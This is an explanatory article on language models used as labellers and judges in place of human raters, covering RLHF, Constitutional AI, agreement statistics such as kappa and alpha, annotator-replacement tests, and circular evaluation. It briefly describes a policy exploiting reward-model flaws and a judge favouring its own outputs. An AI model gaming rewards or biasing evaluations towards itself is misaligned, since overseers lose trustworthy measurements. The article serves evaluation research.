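# AI labellers in place of human raters: agreement, self-preference and circular evaluation

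## What AI labellers do and where they replaced people

An AI labeller is a language model that assigns the labels, ratings or preferences a human rater would otherwise give. A language model is a program that learns from large bodies of text to predict the next word, and developers train it further to make it a usable assistant. Until about 2022, that further training and much of the testing after it depended on people who read and rated what the models wrote. Models now do a large share of that work. An AI labeller that evaluates a model's output is called a judge, and the model that produced the output is called the generator. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM is short for large language model.

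### The work of a human rater

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in some detail what raters did for InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2022 to follow users' instructions. About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test worked from detailed instructions and put their questions to the researchers in a shared chat room. They wrote example answers and also judged the models' answers. They used three formats for judging, all of which AI labellers now use too.

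In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many models. Someone asked who the South African president is. One answer was just "Jacob Zuma", while the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater chose the second, but the choice alone does not show whether the rater preferred it for the name or for the advice.

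A numerical rating places a single output on a scale. OpenAI's contractors scored overall quality from 1 to 7. One sample prompt asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, and a sensible but bland list might get a 5.

A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer kept to the two-paragraph limit the user set, made up facts, or gave harmful advice. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors answer eleven questions of this kind about each output. Unlike a single score such as 5 out of 7, a rubric shows where an answer failed, but it covers only the failures that somebody thought to list.

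### Three jobs for a model

Developers and researchers now hand this work to models for three different purposes.

One use of AI labellers is to supply the training signal, where their labels determine which outputs a model learns to produce more often. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward.

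AI labellers also score finished models. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) calls LLM-as-a-judge the dominant approach to automated evaluation at scale. Besides producing benchmark scores, judges determine whether a new version of a product is good enough to release and monitor running applications for drops in quality or breaches of policy.

Lastly, AI labellers annotate research data, often text that has nothing to do with a model under test. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, name medicine, psychology and social science as fields where this happens. Researchers use models to label papers for literature reviews, extract findings from articles or code texts for cultural themes, and labelling mistakes can end up in published claims about the world.

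Researchers use "annotator" and "judge" loosely. Calderon and colleagues regard judging as a special case of annotating, but use "judge" for both because the word has caught on. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist on which researchers state whether their model annotated or judged. The distinction is worth keeping because a judge reads text that models wrote, sometimes including its own, which it could favour, while a model that labels old newspaper articles may be wrong about them but didn't write any of them.

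### How preferences train a model

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), normally starts from a model that has already been trained to imitate some human-written example answers. Good examples are expensive, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness are hard to capture in one correct answer. Liu and colleagues note that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. RLHF therefore uses comparisons, in three steps.

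First, raters compare answers to the same prompt. To save time, OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at once. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

Second, the developers train a reward model, a separate model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties those numbers to the raters' choices:

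P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, a rater is equally likely to pick either. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance of being picked, and a three-point lead gives it about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices that raters made. Only the difference between scores matters in the formula, so adding ten points to every answer would change nothing. A reward of 4 therefore has no meaning on its own, since the reward model is trained only on which answers these raters preferred to the alternatives they saw.

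Third comes optimisation. The policy writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. Nobody reads these answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this step without any human labels. They also subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, so that the quantity to maximise was roughly

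r(answer) − β · log(p_new(answer) / p_start(answer))

where p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without such a brake the policy can find answers that exploit flaws in the reward model and please no actual rater.

Even in ordinary RLHF, a model assigns the rewards, and people influence the policy only through the comparisons used to train that model. With an AI labeller, a model makes those comparisons too.

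### Constitutional AI

The idea of using AI labellers in place of people goes back to *Constitutional AI* by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022). Anthropic, where they worked, wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests without having human raters label harmful outputs. The researchers replaced those labels with about ten principles written in plain language, which they called the "constitution".

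Their method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful receives a harmful request, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and complies. The researchers then prompt the same model to criticise its answer against a principle and rewrite it. After several rounds, they train a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI labeller answers a multiple-choice question about which one better fits a principle. The reward model learns from these harmlessness labels combined with human comparisons about helpfulness, so AI replaced human labellers only for harmlessness. The rest of the procedure is the same as in RLHF. The general technique is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

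Bai and colleagues had reasons for using AI labels that mattered more than saving money. In earlier work at Anthropic, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, and the assistant had become evasive as a result. Writing the objective as ten principles also lets people read it, which they can't do when it is spread across tens of thousands of separate judgements, and lets developers change it without collecting new labels. Bai and colleagues also wanted to prepare for systems that people could not supervise unaided, though they conceded that automating the decisions might make those decisions harder to see.

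*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) later compared AI and human preferences, and its set-up shows in detail how a labeller works. The prompt contains instructions, a text and two candidate answers numbered 1 and 2. The researchers record the probabilities the model assigns to "1" and "2" as its next word, which give a graded preference, such as 60 to 40, where a human rater would have given a plain choice. Because the order of the candidates can affect the result, they swap the order, ask again and average the two results. They then train a reward model on these averages.

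Another version left out the reward model. The labeller rated each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, was rescaled and used as the reward. For one task, the labeller and the starting policy were the same saved copy of a model, so the model was in effect trained on its own ratings, although people still compared the results at the end.

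### LLM-as-a-judge

Chatbots were hard to score because, by 2023, they were answering open-ended requests with no answer key, such as writing a travel post about Hawaii. Multiple-choice benchmarks could not distinguish the assistants that people liked from the base models they were built on. Older automatic measures, which count the overlap between an output and a reference text, were little use. Human evaluation worked but was slow and expensive.

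In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues proposed using a strong model, mainly GPT-4, in place of human evaluators. Others were also trying this, but they were the first to study it systematically. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected votes from experts and from users of a public website, and compared the model's judgments with both. Agreement was high enough to make the method popular.

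Their judges compared two answers or scored one at a time. Either method could include a reference solution, which helped in mathematics. With pairwise comparison, the number of pairings grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 435 for thirty. Single scores avoid that, but they can miss small differences and are likely to shift when a newer model replaces the judge.

Zheng and colleagues argued that a model's verdicts should resemble a person's because models like GPT-4 had often been trained with RLHF and so already reflected human preferences. That argument is reasonable for the judges of 2023, but it weakens as more of the preferences used to train a judge come from other models.

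### Why laboratories made the change

The most obvious reason to replace human raters with AI labellers is cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling was more than ten times cheaper than human labelling. Speed matters at least as much in practice, because a developer who can score a new version of a model the same day can try many more.

Consistency is a weaker reason to use a model. A model does not tire, and Calderon and colleagues add that it avoids the misread guidelines that trouble human annotation. But when Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and the two other model judges did so less than half the time. Those models are old, and even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart. A more serious problem is that a consistent labeller can still be inaccurate. Forty contractors make different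 mistakes, some of which cancel out, while a single model's systematic error affects all of its labels.

### A model grading its successor

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) shows how far the practice has gone. It covers Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. To audit the model's behaviour, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions in which an "investigator" model set up a simulated situation and probed how Mythos 5.1 acted in it. The investigators were the earlier Claude Mythos 5 and a variant of it trained only to be helpful. Mythos 5 was also the judge, scoring each transcript on several dozen dimensions, such as cooperation with misuse. Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review a near-final draft of the alignment assessment and published its verdict, which was favourable but included reservations.

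People still wrote most of the roughly 2,100 scenarios, experts read hundreds of transcripts, and crowd workers still select preferences for training. The training data also include synthetic text from other models, but the account of training does not name those models. The commentator thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the summary of training for the next version, 5.2, is not meaningfully different.

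Anthropic states that, except where marked, its evaluations share no tooling, prompts or detailed scenarios with training. This prevents the model being trained from practising on the evaluations, but the judge and generator still belong to the same model family, meaning that they come from one developer and share an architecture, training data or ancestry. The company also reports that outside evaluators caught several recent incidents that its own tests did not. The shared model family may not be the reason, since the audit had other gaps, including limited coverage of very long sessions.

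### One model in every role

Suppose a company wants an assistant for tax questions and uses one strong model, M, at every stage. M is wrong about one filing deadline.

1. M writes the training data, several thousand questions with answers. The policy picks up M's phrasing and also the wrong deadline. From here on the errors of the two models are no longer independent.
2. M supplies the preferences. When two answers differ on the deadline, M picks the wrong one, and it may lean towards answers that sound like its own. Optimisation then pushes the policy further towards whatever M rewards.
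3. M grades the result on fresh questions. The policy scores well, deadline included, because M's judgement shaped both the answers and the marks.

This is circular evaluation, because the measure is not independent of what shaped the policy being measured. Using new questions in step 3 does not help, because the problem is in how the answers are marked. Bai et al. and Lee et al. avoided this at that step by having people judge the finished policies.

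The company could instead test M against reference labels, which it treats as correct. This works if an accountant wrote the labels. If a model from the same family as M wrote them, they may contain the same wrong deadline, and M would then pass the test despite its error.

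## How agreement with human raters is measured and tested

Before a company replaces its human raters with an AI judge, it can have both label the same sample of outputs and compare the results. Its conclusion will depend a good deal on the statistic it picks. The same 100 pairs of labels can give 84% agreement on one statistic and a score of 0.11 on another, where 1 is perfect.

### Percent agreement and correlation

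Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Papers on judges often call it exact match or accuracy. Suppose a human rater and a judge read the same 100 answers, and each accepts 90, including 82 that both accept.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human accepts | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Human rejects | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

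The judge and the human both accepted 82 of the 100 answers and both rejected 2, so they agreed on 84%. A judge that accepted every answer without reading it would have agreed with the human on 90%. The 84% also doesn't show that the judge accepted eight of the ten answers that the human rejected. This gives it a false-positive rate, the share of failing outputs that a judge accepts, of 80%.

For numerical ratings, exact agreement is too strict because it treats a 4 and a 1 as equally wrong when the human gave a 5. Researchers often use Pearson's correlation instead, which is 1 when the judge's scores rise in a straight line with the human scores and 0 when there is no linear relation. Correlation ignores whether the judge's scores are too high or too low overall, so a judge that scores every answer two points below the human still has a correlation of 1. This does not matter when comparing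 answers with one another, but it does if a product shows users only the answers that score at least 4.

Calderon and colleagues found a case where correlation and closeness to human scores ranked models differently. In SummEval, a dataset of machine-written summaries, three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5. Of six models from 2024, GPT-4o had the highest correlation with the experts, at 0.54, and the small open model Mistral-v3 had the lowest, at 0.12. The researchers also measured how often a model's score was at least as close to the other experts' scores as one expert's own score was. Mistral-v3 came first on this measure, with 62%, while GPT-4o had 48%. Uneven use of the scale explains part of this difference. When most items deserve nearly the same score, a model that gives that score to everything will usually be close, even if it can't tell a good summary from a bad one.

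### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement of two raters with what they would reach by guessing at their usual rates:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, two raters who each accept 90% of answers at random would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge that accepts everything has a kappa of exactly 0, because its 90% agreement equals the agreement expected by chance.

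Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between two labels on the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between two labels taken at random from the whole pool. In the example, D_o is 0.16. Of the 200 labels, 180 are "accept", so D_e is about 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and alpha is again about 0.11.

The two statistics differ in more complex cases. Kappa compares two raters and, in its basic form, treats all disagreements alike. Alpha works for any number of raters, allows for items that some of them skipped, and can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Neither measures whether the ratings are correct, so a careless human lowers both as much as a careless AI judge does, and both rise when raters make the same mistake.

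### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest comparison of these measures. It uses about 541,000 judgements from 21 models, the newest released in March 2026. The models judged pairs of answers from three benchmarks. MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues built in 2023, has 2,391 comparisons with expert votes. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs with one answer marked as better.

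On MT-Bench, the judges' exact match with people was 79% to 85%, but their kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than exact match for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.51, with an exact match of 85%. Norman and colleagues conclude that exact match, the figure people usually quote in favour of a judge, greatly overstates how well the judge can tell answers apart.

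The direction of that conclusion is right, but chance probably explains only part of the gap. An MT-Bench verdict can be A, B or a tie. If all three were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would require only about 65% agreement. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The exact-match figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them, so rarely calling ties would lower a judge's kappa a lot without lowering its exact-match figure.

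On RewardBench, which has no ties, the gap between percent agreement and kappa averaged only about 10 points. For example, GPT-oss 120B agreed with the reference labels on 94% of pairs and had a kappa of 0.88. With two equally common labels, chance correction alone would give 0.89. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the benchmark, and kappas from different benchmarks are not comparable.

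The ranking of the judges also changed, with Llama 3.3 70B fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The judges' kappas on MT-Bench were so close together that small differences moved a judge several places, while on JudgeBench they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The benchmarks also test different abilities, and a judge that shares people's taste in answers may still miss an error in a proof.

Norman and colleagues also ran most of the judges several times on the same items. Qwen 3 8B was the most stable, with an alpha of 0.99 between its own runs on MT-Bench. It also had the strongest position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench items and 37% of JudgeBench items. Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly as stable on MT-Bench and had the second-strongest position bias. A judge can be both stable and biased, since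 one that always picked the first answer would give the same verdicts on every run regardless of the answers' quality.

The best newer judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed their verdicts on at most 4% of items on either benchmark. GPT-4 did so far more often in 2023, though Zheng and colleagues had tested it on very similar answers. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning to keep the comparison fair, so the results may differ when the models can reason freely. They recommend that anyone validating a judge report kappa or alpha beside exact match, present each pair in both orders, repeat the runs at least three times and use two benchmarks of different kinds.

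### When nearly all labels are the same

Kappa can also understate how good a judge is. RewardBench is usually loaded with the better answer first in every pair, so the correct label is always "A". A judge that picks A 95% of the time then agrees with the reference labels 95% of the time, but chance agreement is also 1 × 0.95 = 95%, so kappa is zero, as it would be for any judge, however good. Norman and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the order within each pair, and the 21 kappas were between 0.62 and 0.90.

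The same thing happens in milder form whenever one label is rare. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, used a model to label the steps that AI agents took in scientific tasks, for example as a hypothesis or a test. Three experts then checked a sample of those labels. The experts agreed on 92.6% of them, yet kappa was 0.067, because they had marked almost every label as correct. One pair of experts agreed on 98.8% of 415 labels and had a kappa just below zero. With so few rejections, a negative kappa means the two never rejected the same label.

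Ríos-García and colleagues therefore also report an adjusted kappa, which sets chance agreement at 50% regardless of how often each label is used. For two labels it is 2 × p_o − 1, and it came to 0.853. This value fairly reflects how rarely the experts disagreed, but it doesn't show that they could agree on which labels were wrong, and the data contained too few rejections to test that. In the example of the 100 answers, a judge that let through eight of ten bad answers would still have an adjusted kappa of 0.68.

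No single statistic solves this problem. A company that needs its judge to catch bad answers should publish the whole table of accepted and rejected answers and add more bad answers to the sample. If the sample has only ten bad answers, a measured false-positive rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate between about 44% and 97%.

### Agreement on items and agreement on rankings

All of these statistics measure agreement on single items. Item-level agreement matters when a judge decides whether to show a particular answer to a user, or when a researcher wants to know what a particular newspaper article says. Someone who runs a leaderboard cares more about which system ranks higher, and a judge that is mediocre on single items can still rank systems correctly.

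Say that people compare two systems, X and Y, on 1,000 prompts and prefer X's answer on 600 of them. A first judge gets a quarter of the comparisons wrong, at random. It takes away about 150 of X's wins and gives X about 100 that belong to Y, which leaves X with about 550. Luck moves that figure by around 14 in either direction, so this judge would put Y ahead less than one time in a thousand. More generally, if people prefer X in a share w of comparisons, and the judge errs at the same rate e whichever system deserves to win, X's expected share of wins is

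0.5 + (w − 0.5) × (1 − 2e)

Random errors shrink X's lead but do not reverse it, as long as e is below one half. A smaller lead takes more prompts to detect. With 100 prompts, the same judge would put Y ahead about one time in ten.

A second judge might err on only 15% of comparisons, but always in Y's favour. X would then lose 150 of its 600 wins, and Y would win by 550 to 450. Adding prompts would only make the wrong result look more certain. Yet this judge would score better than the first judge on item-level statistics, with 85% agreement with people against 75%, and a kappa of 0.71 against 0.49.

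Researchers measure system-level agreement by comparing whole rankings, often with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ten systems form 45 pairs. If a judge ranked nine of them as people do but moved its own model from fifth place to first, four pairs would be in the wrong order and tau would be (41 − 4) / 45, or 0.82. Many readers would take that as good agreement even though the judge had ranked its own model first, so it helps to check each system's position as well as tau.

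Position bias harms judgements of single items but doesn't necessarily distort a ranking of systems. If each system's answers come first half the time, the bias affects both systems about equally and acts like random error. Shuffling the order can't remove a preference for one system's style, because the style is the same in either position.

### Comparing the model with one more rater

Calderon and colleagues point out that the usual measures of agreement have no agreed threshold for deciding whether an AI judge can replace a person, so a kappa of 0.5, for example, does not settle the question. People also disagree with one another, so even a good human rater would fall short of a perfect score. In their results, GPT-4o was an acceptable substitute for the raters on a word-association dataset, where it matched the majority label on only 38% of items, but not on MT-Bench, where it matched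 68%. The word-association task had 16 possible labels, and the human raters agreed with each other only a third of the time.

The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, compares the model with each human rater in turn. It needs at least three raters who have labelled the same set of items, usually 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one rater, say Carla, and uses the other raters' labels as the reference. Suppose Anna and Ben both call a comment rude, Carla calls it harmless, and the model calls it rude. The model does better than Carla on that item because it matches both remaining raters and she matches neither. If the model and Carla do equally well on an item, both get credit.

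After going through all the items, the researcher tests whether the model's share of successes is higher than Carla's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. The allowance is 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts. The researcher repeats the process leaving out Anna, then Ben, and corrects for having run several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models from 2024 passed with some form of prompt.

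A test like this needs the same people to label many items, but crowd workers join and leave, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. In one dataset of persuasiveness ratings, no rater had labelled more than two of the items that researchers later used to test judges.

### The AltRA-Test step by step

The test in *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with a typical member of the whole pool of raters, which removes the need to record which rater gave each label. It requires at least three human labels for each item.

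1. Draw a new sample from the labelled items at random, putting each item back after drawing it. Drawing 300 times from 300 items will pick some of them more than once and miss others. Statisticians call this a bootstrap, and it shows how far a result depends on which items happened to be in the data.
2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human labels at random. These make up the all-human panel. Then swap one of the three for the model's label to make a mixed panel.
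3. Compute Krippendorff's alpha across all the items, once for the all-human panels (R_h) and once for the mixed panels (R_m).
4. Take the difference and add a margin that grows with human disagreement: R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h).
5. Repeat all this several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least about 95% of the repeats.

The margin lets the model increase disagreement by at most a tenth. Human raters have an alpha of 0.60 on the SummEval summaries, so their disagreement is 0.40, the margin is 0.04, and a mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.56. Where human raters have an alpha of 0.90, the mixed panel's may fall only to 0.89. The margin shrinks in proportion for panels of more than three, since one label in ten affects alpha less than one in three.

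The repeats in step 5 protect against a model passing because of a lucky sample. With their best prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the SummEval panel's alpha from 0.60 to 0.65 and passed, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite lowered it to 0.58 and failed. Flash-Lite's average result was within the margin, but its results varied too much between repeats.

Alpha is only a proxy for whether the model labels items more accurately than a person would. Omar and colleagues tested how well it works using simulated raters, for whom they knew the true labels. With 200 items, simulated models that made fewer errors than the people passed 98% of the time, and those that made more errors passed about 1% of the time. With 100 items, the more accurate models passed 88% of the time. On tasks with only two possible labels, they passed 82% of the time even with 200 items.

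The test could also be checked on one real dataset, CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs whose correct categories are known. Its human raters are right 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

### Results on 20 datasets

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Some models can't handle every medium, so there were 201 pairs of a model and a dataset. With a standard prompt asking the model to reason before answering, 71 pairs passed, or 35%. When each judge used its best prompt, 95 passed, or 47%. A few of the extra 24 may have passed by luck, since choosing the best of up to five prompts gives a judge up to five attempts at the test.

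The overall pass rate is a poor guide to any particular judge, because 11 of the 18 were small open models with no more than about 14 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets. GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of the 17 it could attempt, no more than Gemma 3 12B, the best of the small open models.

Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the model. On CEBaB, where raters give restaurant reviews a star rating, all 11 text judges passed. The human raters had an alpha of 0.72, and swapping in any of the judges raised it to between 0.77 and 0.79. On Persuasion, where people rated how persuasive a text was, no judge passed. The human raters had an alpha of 0.31, and swapping in a judge with the standard prompt lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.18.

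Some of those Persuasion figures are lower than random labels would produce. When a model replaces one of three human raters, only one of the three pairs of raters is still all human. If the model labels at random but gives each label as often as people do, the other two pairs agree only by chance, and alpha drops to about a third of its human value, here 0.10. All three Gemini models scored below 0.10, probably because they used the scale differently from people as well as disagreeing about which texts were persuasive.

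AI judges could fail even when human raters agreed closely. People who rated the intensity of loneliness in texts had an alpha of 0.90, but no judge brought the mixed panel above 0.69. The people evidently knew what to look for, so this failure is clearly the models'.

In 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, the mixed panel agreed more than the all-human panel. In those cases the model was probably a better choice than another rater from the same pool. Prompts made only a modest difference. A majority vote over three prompts did best, with 41% of pairs passing, compared with 35% to 37% for each prompt alone.

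The test also requires fairly few labelled items. Judges that passed with 300 items typically needed about 110 to pass. Researchers who can collect three labels on each of 100 or so items can therefore usually find out whether a model is suitable for their task.

The alt-test and the AltRA-Test can lead to different decisions. Both could be run on nine of the datasets, where they gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases. That is 72% agreement, with a kappa of about 0.44 if the tests are treated as two raters. On EPIC, a dataset about irony, nine judges passed the AltRA-Test and none passed the alt-test. We can't tell which test was right because EPIC has no correct labels. Since the choice of test can change the outcome, a researcher should choose it before seeing the results.

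### When a pass means little

The margin grows as human agreement falls, so very noisy raters make the test easy to pass. By the same reasoning about pairs, if one member of a panel of three gives random labels, the panel's alpha falls by about two thirds. This drop is smaller than the margin when human alpha is below about 0.13. In simulations, Omar and colleagues found that a model giving random labels never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed 6% to 12% of the time when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62% to 92% of the time when alpha was below 0.05.

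They therefore advise against using the test when human alpha is under 0.2. Several of their own datasets fall below this threshold, including those of people's preferences between generated images, voices and videos. On SOMOS, where people rated the quality of synthetic speech with an alpha of 0.05, all seven audio judges passed with their best prompts. Although this resembles the result on CEBaB, the SOMOS raters shared hardly any judgement for the models to match. Calderon and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately recruit poor raters to make a model look good. Anyone who reports a pass should also report how well the human raters agreed.

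Testing a model against a whole pool of raters can hide minority views. In simulations with a larger and a smaller group of raters who disagreed, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that faithfully followed a small minority rarely did. Omar and colleagues looked for the same effect in DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed against the whole pool. When the researchers ran the test separately for 13 groups by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. The failures were narrow, and with 13 tests per model one or two might be chance, so they are weak evidence against those three models, but they do show that a model can pass against the whole pool and still fail against a group within it.

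Studies of disagreement itself can use a stricter version of the test, which a model also fails if it makes the panel's labels too uniform. This version needs far more data. In simulations with 300 items, models exactly as noisy as the people passed it only about half the time.

Errors that people and the model share are harder to deal with. If the raters and the model all accept a fluent but false claim as accurate, the model gets credit for the mistake, while a model that spots it loses credit. When Omar and colleagues gave simulated people a common error that the model did not have, the share of better models that passed fell from 98% to 91%. No test that uses human labels as its reference can detect a shared error, and adding more raters of the same kind does not help. Detecting one requires another source of truth, such as a program that checks the answer or an expert who knows more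 than the raters.

The test also replaces only one label in three, whereas a laboratory that adopts a judge usually replaces all of them, removing the two human labels that could outvote the model's systematic mistakes. A judge can pass the test and still be biased towards one system. If that system wrote a tenth of the answers in the sample, the bias leaves the other nine tenths of the judge's labels unaffected and may barely change the panel's alpha.

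## How closely AI labels match human labels

AI judges match people about as well as people match each other when choosing the better of two chat answers or comparing an answer with a reference. They often match people much less well in specialist work. Because people also disagree with one another, a figure for agreement between AI and people means little without the figure for agreement between people on the same task.

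### The results that created confidence

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 58 people, most of them graduate students. Six models answered the 80 MT-Bench questions, and GPT-4 and the people judged the answers in pairs. On the first question of each conversation, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

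Two raters guessing at random would agree half the time if ties are excluded and a third of the time if they are included. Corrected for chance, GPT-4's agreement with people is 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them, compared with 0.62 and 0.45 between people. The scores with ties are more informative because excluding ties drops about a third of the votes, including some where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. The researchers counted those as ties.

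The choice of models also made the task easier. Any competent judge can tell GPT-4's answers from those of LLaMA-13B, a small model not trained as an assistant. GPT-4 nearly always agreed with people when one model was much better than the other, but only about 70% of the time when the two were close. A developer choosing between two versions of one product mostly faces close comparisons.

In the other early result, Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli reported in 2023 that ChatGPT labelled text better than crowd workers did. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, add that the model, GPT-3.5, did not outperform trained annotators, though a later study by Törnberg found that GPT-4 did. Outperforming crowd workers is a fairly low standard, so the 2023 result was not a strong reason to replace trained annotators.

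Later work showed that high agreement on one task doesn't carry over to others. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 test on 20 datasets in which agreement with people varied widely between models and kinds of data. It also notes that many strong judges of that time did only slightly better than chance on JudgeBench's objectively checkable pairs. Norman and colleagues' 2026 results show that this is no longer true of the best judges.

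### Recent results beside the human figure

Han and colleagues had three experts and 54 AI judges compare each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer and mark it right, partly right or wrong. In *Eudaimonia*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used yes-or-no checks to find out whether chatbots flattered users or posed as human. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), people and an AI judge decided whether a model had held its position or given in when challenged.

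Two other studies needed raters with more expertise. In *NormasTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) asked four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts to rate how relevant legal documents were to search queries. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), experts graded the work of AI agents on long financial tasks.

| Task | Source | Measure | People with each other | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
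| Comparing answers with a reference | Han and colleagues | Kappa | 0.80 | 0.81 (best judge) |
| Yes-or-no checks on chatbot replies | Huang and colleagues | Kappa | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Whether a model gave in | *Beyond Social Pressure* | Kappa | 0.40 | 0.41 to 0.47 |
| Relevance of legal documents | Fernandes and colleagues | Weighted kappa | 0.55 to 0.73 | 0.32 to 0.53 |
| Long financial tasks | *FrontierFinance* | Correlation | 0.99 | 0.63 |

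The figures can be compared only within a row, because the tasks and measures differ between rows. On the first three tasks, an AI judge did about as well as another person would have. On the last two it did clearly worse, even though the experts agreed with each other reasonably well on legal documents and almost perfectly on finance. The human figure for *Beyond Social Pressure* comes from only 30 items, so it could easily be off by 0.2 or more.

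### How a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other

Four of the judges that Han and colleagues tested agreed with the experts noticeably more than the experts agreed among themselves. The researchers call these four "super-consistent" and leave open whether the judges are more reliable than people or just simplify difficult cases.

The rate at which human raters agree with each other is not an upper limit on how often an AI judge can agree with them. Suppose two people each mislabel 10% of yes-or-no items at random. They agree when both are right (81% of items) or both are wrong (1%), so they agree on 82% of items. A judge that never makes a mistake agrees with each of them on 90%. A judge that only matches the human rate of 82% may still make as many mistakes as a person does.

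An AI judge can more easily reach high agreement with humans when researchers average the human ratings first. In *FinTrace* (2026), two people rated the quality of AI agents' final answers to financial questions from 1 to 5. Their agreement with each other was 0.57, while the judge's agreement with their average was 0.72. Averaging cancels some of each person's error, so the judge was compared with a steadier target than either person was. A fair test would compare the judge with each person separately, as Han and colleagues did.

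Half of the 54 judges in *Judge's Verdict* fell within or above the human range. A judge's general ability seems to have mattered little. Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, had a correlation of 0.88 with the experts' average score, while the chat version of GPT-5 had 0.81. Qwen3-30B, small enough to run on a single powerful computer, had a kappa of 0.78.

AI judges probably agree closely with humans when given a reference answer because they mostly have to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. Short factual answers leave hardly any room for disagreement. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge with access to the correct answers matched a human annotator on 98% to 100% of items. Human graders agreed with each other at a similar rate, about 98%, on a deliberately simple task of this kind in *Judging the Judges* (2024).

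### Specialist work

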